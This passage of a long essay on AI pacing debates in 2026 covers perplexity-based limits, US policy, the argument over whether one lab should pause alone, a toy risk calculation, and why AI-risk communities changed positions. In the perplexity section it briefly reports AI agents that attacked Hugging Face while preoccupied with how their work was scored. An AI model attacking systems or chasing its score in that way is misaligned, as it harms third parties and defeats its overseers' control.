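Anthropic's last point matters for judging any promise to slow down, because a company that stops releasing models but lets its researchers use them protects the public from misuse while still speeding up its own progress. Outsiders would then know less about how capable AI had become. Delaying releases therefore doesn't necessarily delay capabilities, and only rules about internal use, such as the waiting period, address that problem.

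Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September. Two months later, on the day of the company's stock market debut, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reports.

### Whether perplexity can serve as a speed limit

Limiting capabilities requires a way to measure them. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Altman and Brockman adopted it as their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, where *L* is the loss that Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, meaning the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

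Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and later training mainly puts it to use. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

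A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage here, because better pre-training methods lower a model's perplexity and so would count towards the limit, however little computing they use.

The main weakness is that a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores hardly changed over that period, according to OpenAI's own figures. Models still became far more useful, because labs used reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful results, to teach them to reason at length before answering.

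In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, he compared those with equal perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of tests rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading labs, a year's progress would take at most about 23 months under the limit. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to them, since labs that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

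Scores are also hard to compare between labs, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that each needs 200 bits to encode it. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, they need 2 and 2.5 bits per token, which gives perplexities of 4 and 5.7. Labs could correct for this by measuring bits per character, but they would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

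A score also doesn't show what a model can do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Nor can the score be used to compare models with people, although OpenAI wants limits relative to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at guessing the next token.

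Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

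The last objection may be the most serious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed preoccupied with how their work was scored, and reinforcement learning trains models to get high scores. If a limit on perplexity led labs to use more reinforcement learning, it could slow capabilities progress somewhat while making this kind of misbehaviour more common.

Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do, because they give companies a reason to develop better safeguards. But Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February partly because it couldn't tell when a model had crossed such a threshold. A law would give that judgement to someone more independent, but wouldn't make it easier. Lifland and colleagues would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. This is simpler to count but, like limits on training, would need tightening as methods improve. No lab has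 proposed a measure that is both easy to check and closely tied to danger, so it is probably sensible to track several and treat a sharp rise in any of them as a reason to pause and investigate.

### Washington declines to slow down

The lab leaders' plans depend on governments, but President Trump opposed slowing down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon records that he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

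Trump's government has taken smaller steps. It agreed with China to share information about AI dangers, and in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, labs promised to establish safety standards. Amodei said the accord also encouraged evaluators like Anthropic's. Reuters reported that by November Trump was saying he didn't mind guardrails, but according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that month, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

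Amodei shares Trump's concern about China but draws different conclusions from it. In the November essay, he argued that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and lists three bills that Amodei supports to that end, including one on chip security. Congress may be more receptive than the president. The Democrats won the House in November, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority, Johnson reports.

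The government has been more willing to ask for restraint on one narrow subject, cryptography research. On December 5, after first telling the government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings, but they didn't announce a pause.

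## Autumn 2026: Should one company stop on its own?

OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their 2026 pauses to be short. That autumn, people who had worried about AI for years argued over whether a company that thinks its work could kill everyone should go further and stop, even if its rivals don't. Almost all of them wanted a worldwide pause, but they disagreed about what to do without one.

Scott Alexander started the argument with a LessWrong post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for a view he thought had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his description of it. The view holds that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its employees should quit, including those who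 work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. The view also holds that a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if China carries on.

### Alexander's case for staying in the race

Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. He uses "Plan A" for any attempt at a global pause, which is broader than the scenario of that name that he promoted in July. "Plan C" is whatever people do if there is no such pause. His argument, in Mowshowitz's summary and with the unstated steps filled in, goes roughly like this:

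1. A global pause would be best, and people should work for it, but it probably won't happen.
2. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones where the race continued and careful companies handled it well.
3. Careful companies can do this only if they are near the front and employ people who care about alignment.
4. If those companies stop alone, or those people quit, less careful companies will build the most powerful AI.
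5. Stopping alone therefore throws away much of the chance of surviving a race. Alexander thinks it makes a global pause less likely too.

He acknowledges that SURA could make sense to someone who holds some combination of four other beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least during a race; that racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause.

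The fourth premise resembles a reason Alexander gave in 2022 for leaving AI companies alone. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends it in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). Decker thinks companies can reduce the danger by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks risky, but only if they have a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The racing model of 2013 predicts this. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of his sponsor.

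Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. That makes an immediate pause less urgent, but it also means a company would lose less by pausing, because after a three-month stop it would have years to regain its lead before the lead mattered.

### Whether it is wrong to build it at all

Mowshowitz starts from the simpler idea that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should normally stop, and needs "a damn good reason" not to. He isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules rather than results), but he thinks building superintelligence in these conditions looks wrong by most such rules.

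Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related complaint about Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. As he describes it, careful companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin says that in practice this is the same as the cruder plan of American technologists who simply want to win, because under both plans the people who think they are the good guys should accelerate.

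His test is whether the world would be better if everyone followed the same rule, an idea he took from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Plan C does badly on this test. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be safer than OpenAI. Some of them may have been right, but if every group that trusts itself races, there are more racers either way.

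Alexander's answer appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to a mutual pause, and his second is for the most careful companies to agree to one among themselves. He accepts that they might fail to agree, but he doesn't think people who have tried their hardest to reach a deal and failed should then press the better side to surrender. He opposes war, for instance, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

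Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second militia or arrest it too.

The right comparison depends largely on whether the builders can control what they build. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine because it does roughly what its commanders order. If a careful company can align a superintelligence, that superintelligence could similarly protect people from a careless company's. If it can't, its own AI might kill everyone too. Alexander relied on the second possibility in 2015, when he compared OpenAI's openness to mailing out instructions for atom bombs.

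### What resignations achieve

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. But he disputes how often the two goals conflict, and expects most of the actions in question to help with both. He thinks the world needs people working on each goal, though any one person or group need not work on both. Extreme versions of SURA could make a race more dangerous, but he thinks reasonable ones would probably make it safer, though he isn't sure.

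He is more confident that people who leave a major lab and raise the alarm have an effect. Some evidence supports this. Nate Soares describes a September interview in which the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and said Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, went on to lead the group behind one of the two main proposals for an international slowdown.

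Alexander could point out that OpenAI kept competing after such departures, without its Superalignment team, though that team seems to have had little influence even before its leaders resigned. A safety researcher who can delay a release gives up much more influence by leaving than one whose employer ignores them, so the same advice probably doesn't suit both.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving (2026), a safety researcher who helped invent the debate method, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea, and says that Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's preferred version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps also smaller experiments meant to improve capabilities. It moves staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't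 lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

This avoids much of the harm described in Alexander's fourth premise, because the lab keeps its income and staff and so can return to the race. It can also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would then invite other companies and governments to help improve the definition until the rules could apply to them too.

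Irving disagrees that a lab should promise to pause only if its rivals do, though the lab would seem to give up less that way than by pausing first. To keep such a promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals are slowing down, or would slow down if it did. The evidence will usually be ambiguous, and he says companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Anthropic has already had trouble judging when its own models crossed a threshold, even though it has direct access to them.

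Irving's pause also requires a company to make a judgement about its rivals, but only after it has stopped training. A company that can't decide what the evidence means will probably keep training if it has only promised to pause. If it has already stopped, it will probably stay stopped, at least until investors and customers lose patience.

### How likely a rival must be to follow

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a lab can resume after pausing. Suppose there are two labs, and AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if neither pauses. If both pause, the risk falls to 10 percent. If only the more careful lab pauses, and it stays stopped while its rival overtakes it, the risk rises to 24 percent. If it instead resumes after seeing that the rival hasn't paused, the risk is 21 percent, because it has lost some ground.

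Let *m* be the probability that the rival matches the pause. If the first lab stays stopped whatever happens, the risk is

10*m* + 24(1 − *m*) = 24 − 14*m*,

which is below 20 only if *m* is above 4/14, or about 29 percent. If the lab resumes when the rival doesn't follow, the risk is

10*m* + 21(1 − *m*) = 21 − 11*m*,

and *m* has to be above only 1/11, or about 9 percent. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *c* is the risk that a failed pause adds and *g* is the risk that a successful one removes.

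The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second and third rows, a failed pause that ends still adds a quarter of the risk added by a failed pause that doesn't end.

| Change to the assumptions | Threshold if the lab stays stopped | Threshold if it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 9% |
| The careful lab is much safer, so being overtaken means a 30 percent risk | 50% | 20% |
| The careful lab is barely safer, so being overtaken means a 21 percent risk | 9% | 2% |
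| A joint pause lowers the risk only to 17 percent | 57% | 25% |
| Racing is far more dangerous, with an 80 percent risk that a joint pause halves and a failed pause raises by the same 4 or 1 points | 9% | 2% |
| There are three rivals, and all must match | 66% for each | 45% for each |

Alexander and Decker would probably say that 24 percent is too low, because they think a lot depends on who leads. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race would say a careful leader is only slightly safer than a careless one, so they can support a unilateral stop even if they think rivals will almost certainly ignore it.

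The last row assumes the rivals would decide independently, which they wouldn't. If a second company pauses, it becomes easier for a third to pause. But one company that sees a chance to get ahead can also spoil a pause that all the others want.

Irving's point about ambiguous evidence matters here too, because the 9 percent threshold assumes that the first lab can tell what its rival has done. If the lab is wrong one time in five, in either direction, the threshold rises to 17 percent. Sometimes it stays stopped while the rival secretly carries on, and sometimes it resumes and ruins a pause that was working, which again leaves a 21 percent risk. If it is wrong about two times in five, the option of resuming gives it no advantage over staying stopped.

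Better auditing could reduce such mistakes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run on their chips and publish the share of their computing that goes to capabilities research. In its example, that share is 66 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would fail if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, which is small compared with a drop from 66 to 20. However, rivals would have to accept the audits. A lab that wanted this evidence would need their agreement before it paused, or would have to hope that its pause persuaded them to agree.

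The lab that pauses also has a trust problem. Days after Amodei's September essay, Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. A rival that suspects a pause is a publicity stunt won't match it.

The calculation compares only the chances of catastrophe, 10 and 20 percent, so it also ignores what people lose if superintelligence never arrives. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that this loss is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The pseudonymous author says that recent progress has depended on a huge rise in investment, and that a pause would probably break the momentum and bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), thinks there is little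 risk that people would stop AI and then not restart for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

Anthropic's shares rose in response to its six-week delay, which is slight evidence that short pauses don't frighten investors. A worldwide halt lasting years would be very different, and wolajacy may well be right that investors would withdraw their money. But computers would keep getting cheaper and the existing methods would still be known, so AI development seems much more likely to restart slowly than to be abandoned permanently.

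### Stopping first to show China

Anthropic's leaders reject a pause by one company. The company said that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks, a line the education writer Stephen Downes quoted in a comment on Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against the United States delaying alone.

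The AI Futures Project wants the steps in the reverse order. In their response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the other side is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. Only if that failed, and China seemed determined to race regardless, would developers resume. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down by other means. This plan resembles Irving's pause, with countries in place of companies.

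The dispute over order stems from a disagreement about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland and colleagues interpret Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. They expect safety to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so they think a plan without China can't succeed. If they are right, waiting for a verified freeze before slowing down uses up time that negotiators need.

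A pause could persuade Beijing because it requires a sacrifice, unlike a speech about guardrails. Beijing could also see it as a chance to catch up. If MIRI's estimate of China's lag is right, American negotiators would have perhaps six months to find out how Beijing had interpreted the pause. A pause by one company would send a much weaker signal, since Chinese officials would see the other American labs still training.

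### Gaining a lead in order to spend it

If nobody pauses, Plan C depends on a careful company having a lead and using it well. In late November, the pseudonymous CA23 published a long critique of this idea, based on Anthropic's actions rather than its statements. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and will then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. After that, CA23 expects Anthropic to let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a pivotal act, one decisive use of powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

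Amodei describes the strategy differently. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the race to the top means setting an example, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Both descriptions could be partly true, since he has also written about using a lead to make time for safety research, though he meant a lead held by democracies.

CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed but also presents arguments for it. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has worked out from beginning to end. Anthropic's current models behave better than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Two other arguments rest on more contentious beliefs. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available. And since people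 today aren't especially moral, there might be a case for Anthropic gathering power. That argument would trouble anyone who fears rule by one company, and Anthropic's staff would be poor judges of it.

The most damaging objection is that the lead would probably last less than a month. If AI helpers by then make safety research ten times as fast, a month's pause would produce ten months of work. That might be enough if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but not if Lifland is right that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. The careful companies could extend the time by pausing together, as Alexander hopes, but this would require rivals to agree, and the same requirement makes a pause hard to arrange today.

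A short lead also weakens the case against stopping. If Anthropic could be careful for only a month longer than its rivals, the world would lose little if it fell behind, and the 24 percent in the calculation should be closer to 20. Anthropic also wouldn't have to give up its influence. Mowshowitz points out that a company can run the race to the top from second place, and that Amodei admits this. Alexander's argument is strongest if the careful company has a long lead, or if its falling behind would put someone truly reckless in front.

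### Evidence that could move each side

The most useful evidence for a unilateral pause would be a rival pausing in response. OpenAI's two pauses were poor tests of this because the company stopped to repair its own safeguards. Anthropic's delay is a better test, although it covers only pre-training. The thresholds above would look easier to reach if another leading lab responded by postponing a comparable training run and let outside evaluators confirm the delay, if a Chinese lab slowed down, or if the Chinese government offered inspections.

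Alexander's side would gain support if competitors answered a pause by moving more chips into capabilities research or hiring the paused company's researchers. It would also gain support if a lab's safety practices clearly got worse after its most worried employees left, or if one of the careful companies used a real lead to hold back a dangerous model and made progress on alignment in the meantime.

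This evidence becomes available at different times for the two strategies. A lab can try a pause of a few months now, watch what its rivals do and resume if they ignore the pause. But nobody can find out whether a company will use its lead to work on safety until it has both the lead and a dangerous model, and by then it may be too late for the other labs to try anything else.

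## Evidence, money or changing membership: testing explanations of the shifts

The reasons people in the AI risk communities changed their positions in the past partly determine how far to trust a lab that promises to use its lead for safety. They may have learned something new about AI, or followed their financial and competitive interests. The communities may have gained and lost members while individuals kept the same views. Or people may have kept much the same goals but changed their view of what rivals and governments would do. Several of these explanations can be true of one person, but they predict different things about who would change position, when, and in which direction.

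### New facts about AI

If new facts drove the shifts, people should have changed their positions soon after surprising results, whether or not they had a stake in the outcome. Several people did. Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom ran an AI company, spoke out within two months of GPT-4's release. Altman was running OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Axios reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

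Some people can name the observation that changed their view. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a commenter called Nick, who used to think slowing AI was like slightly delaying a roller coaster. Nick wrote that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents had since sped up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might decide the outcome. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but now half wishes it were harder.

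New facts about AI explain the timing of these shifts better than their direction. Amodei's group concluded from the scaling laws of 2020 that powerful AI was coming, and they founded a company to build it. Karnofsky came to think the world should pause partly because of GPT-4, while Belrose thought GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned. People interpreted each result according to their existing beliefs about alignment and other developers. Yudkowsky's complete reversal in 2002 didn't follow any new fact about AI.

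### The charge of regulatory capture

If financial interest explains the shifts, we would expect people to favour building AI when they can raise money for it, and restraint when it would hold back their competitors. Critics alleged such self-interest long before the labs asked for a slowdown. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that some of the people warning about AI were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

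David Sacks, another investor, was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's council of science advisers. In July he said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). American start-ups build on Chinese open models, and he was objecting for that reason to claims that the models relied on stolen intellectual property.

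Sacks responded to the lab leaders' September call by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

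EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation that September, raises the possibility that the slowdown is a "strategic retreat" and suggests several ways the labs might profit from it. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Sanders's proposed ban. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller companies, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. Labs could earn back some of the enormous sums they had spent on their existing models. And if progress was stalling anyway, they could use safety as an excuse.

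People who want regulation can share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Parts of the charge are weak. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up contradicts the idea that the labs were hiding a plateau. The law Amodei proposed in November would preserve liability, which Sacks feared it would override. Anthropic has also admitted outside inspectors and restricted how it uses its own products in research, which a cartel would have little reason to do.

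Sacks has a better case on antitrust. An agreement among competitors to slow down is something antitrust law exists to prevent, and Amodei acknowledged the legal difficulty. Export controls on chips also handicap some of Anthropic's competitors, whatever else they achieve.

### What early warnings prove

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the broader accusation that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators. He argues that independent experts are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

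His main example is Amodei, who discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

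This is strong evidence that the fear was sincere, since nobody in 2013 would have invented it to protect a company founded in 2021. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon also wrote, in a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone it down for the press.

But sincere fear doesn't explain the decision to build AI. Three people in the 2013 conversation shared an early interest in the danger but chose differently: Amodei now runs Anthropic, Karnofsky works there and Yudkowsky campaigns for a ban. The difference might come from other beliefs, such as how hard each of them thinks alignment is, but it might also come from money, status or the wish to win.

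Financial interest can influence even sincere people. Someone who fears AI and owns part of an AI company may have to decide whether an ambiguous test result is alarming enough to stop work, knowing that stopping would cost a fortune. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure when he explained why Anthropic rewrote its policy.

Money can also determine who runs the labs without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a hundred people fear AI equally, and half conclude that careful people should build it. Investors will fund only that half. Ten years later, everyone from the group who runs a lab will sincerely believe in building AI, but that won't be evidence that building it was right.

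Alexander jokes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun dismissed the danger for years before he started the company, so his example is weak evidence that a financial stake makes people less worried.

### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

Some scholars think builders have benefited especially from the belief that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does. Fisher and Severini trace this belief from Vinge to Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable", and to DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, whose 2023 book treats technology as if it followed its own logic. They argue that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because companies and countries that expect somebody to build general AI race to be first. In their view, if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because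 enough powerful competitors thought it was.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, puts more emphasis on investors. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check the promise and money keeps coming in. He argues that deep hype makes the future look unavoidable, justifies acceleration, and lets investors present an extreme gamble as a duty to humanity.

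However, many people held the belief without profiting from it. Vinge was a computer scientist and novelist with no AI company to promote. Bostrom was an academic philosopher when he argued in 2002 that nobody could reliably ban a lucrative technology. Yudkowsky's institute had no product and little money when he planned to evade any regulation of AI. Financial interest therefore isn't needed to produce the belief, though it may do more to explain why people who have raised money, such as the founders of OpenAI and Mechanize, still hold it.

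Belsunces Gonçalves also describes the promoters of general AI as rejecting democratic regulation. That description fits Andreessen, but not the lab leaders who asked for new laws in 2026. MIRI is a good test of Fisher and Severini's argument, because its view of the danger hardly changed in 2023. It began to campaign for a halt when a halt no longer seemed completely impossible, which suggests that belief in inevitability had kept it from doing so earlier.

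### Who answered and who signed

Turnover can change a group's average opinion substantially. Suppose that 20 percent of a forum's old members want a slowdown, compared with 70 percent of newcomers. If newcomers grow from 10 to 60 percent of the forum, overall support doubles from 25 to 50 percent without anyone changing their mind. To rule this out, a survey has to question the same people repeatedly, but the main surveys of AI researchers take a new sample each time.

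Katja Grace has led the largest of these surveys four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. When asked which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose slower than the current speed, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster.

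According to Alexander, the 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

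The rise from about a third to more than half suggests a real change, but the questions and samples differed. Even within Grace's series, the 2022 survey drew on two publication venues and the 2023 survey on six. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 questions and to effective altruism's influence on the project. These are stronger reasons to doubt the exact percentages than to doubt a trend between surveys that ask the same questions.

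Opinion also depends heavily on which experts a survey reaches. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
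| General AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

In Field's survey, most of the roughly ten safety researchers wanted general AI "eventually, but not soon", while 36 percent of industry respondents preferred rapid development. If safety researchers are generally more cautious, a community that recruits them will become more cautious too, which would support the turnover explanation. But the safety group was too small, and drawn too heavily from a single fellowship, to show what safety researchers in general think about a pause.

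Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

The July 2026 statement on pacing provides another comparison. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

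| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These rates are rough, because LinkedIn's totals are imprecise and include people with no role in research. Trask gave no rates by seniority, but senior staff clearly signed more often. At least five of Anthropic's co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so those who didn't sign may simply not have been asked. A signature also doesn't show support for an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to didn't want one.

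Anthropic's higher rate fits the changing-membership explanation, since the company attracts recruits who care about safety. It would also fit financial interest if a slowdown helped Anthropic most, and some employees may have followed their chief executive. But people at the same company can disagree. Meta's chief scientist for AI signed, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

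Turnover also fails to explain OpenAI's behavior. Losing much of its safety staff in 2024 should have made the company less cautious, but in 2026 it paused training twice and its leaders called for limits. The best-documented shifts all involve individuals changing their minds, as Amodei, Karnofsky and Hinton did. Famous people's views are better recorded, though, so turnover may matter more among ordinary members.

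### Whether people had wanted to stop all along

Some apparent changes of mind may only have been changes in what people were willing to say. In October 2023, Leahy and a co-author, Gabe, accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its wish to stop. They said too many people had told them that a halt would be good but infeasible, and that they would lose credibility by asking for one. These people promoted milder policies instead, while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe still called this lying, because it predictably led others to believe something false. The silence also made Leahy and Gabe's own campaign harder, because people told them that most of the safety community disagreed with them. They wrote that "the loudest silence" came from Christiano.

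Commenters replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. One pointed out that many people in the community might not believe in a halt at all, and feared that Leahy and Gabe's standard would lead to accusations of dishonesty against people who honestly disagreed. Another, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought movements need people who compromise.

A more sympathetic commenter cited Altman's testimony to the US Senate that May. A senator had asked about Altman's old warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, but steered the question towards jobs, which Altman then discussed. Another witness, Gary Marcus, complained that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world", but still didn't mention extinction.

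The charge was unfair to Christiano. On the day of the post, he wrote on the same forum that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk more than responsible scaling policies, though it would be costly and hard to achieve. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He seems to have changed his estimate rather than revealed a view he had been hiding.

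Careful wording remained common in 2026. Soares accused the July statement's drafters of "softpedaling" and wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Those who signed the agreed text still disagreed about stopping. One OpenAI signatory opposed it, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban.

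### What people expected others to do

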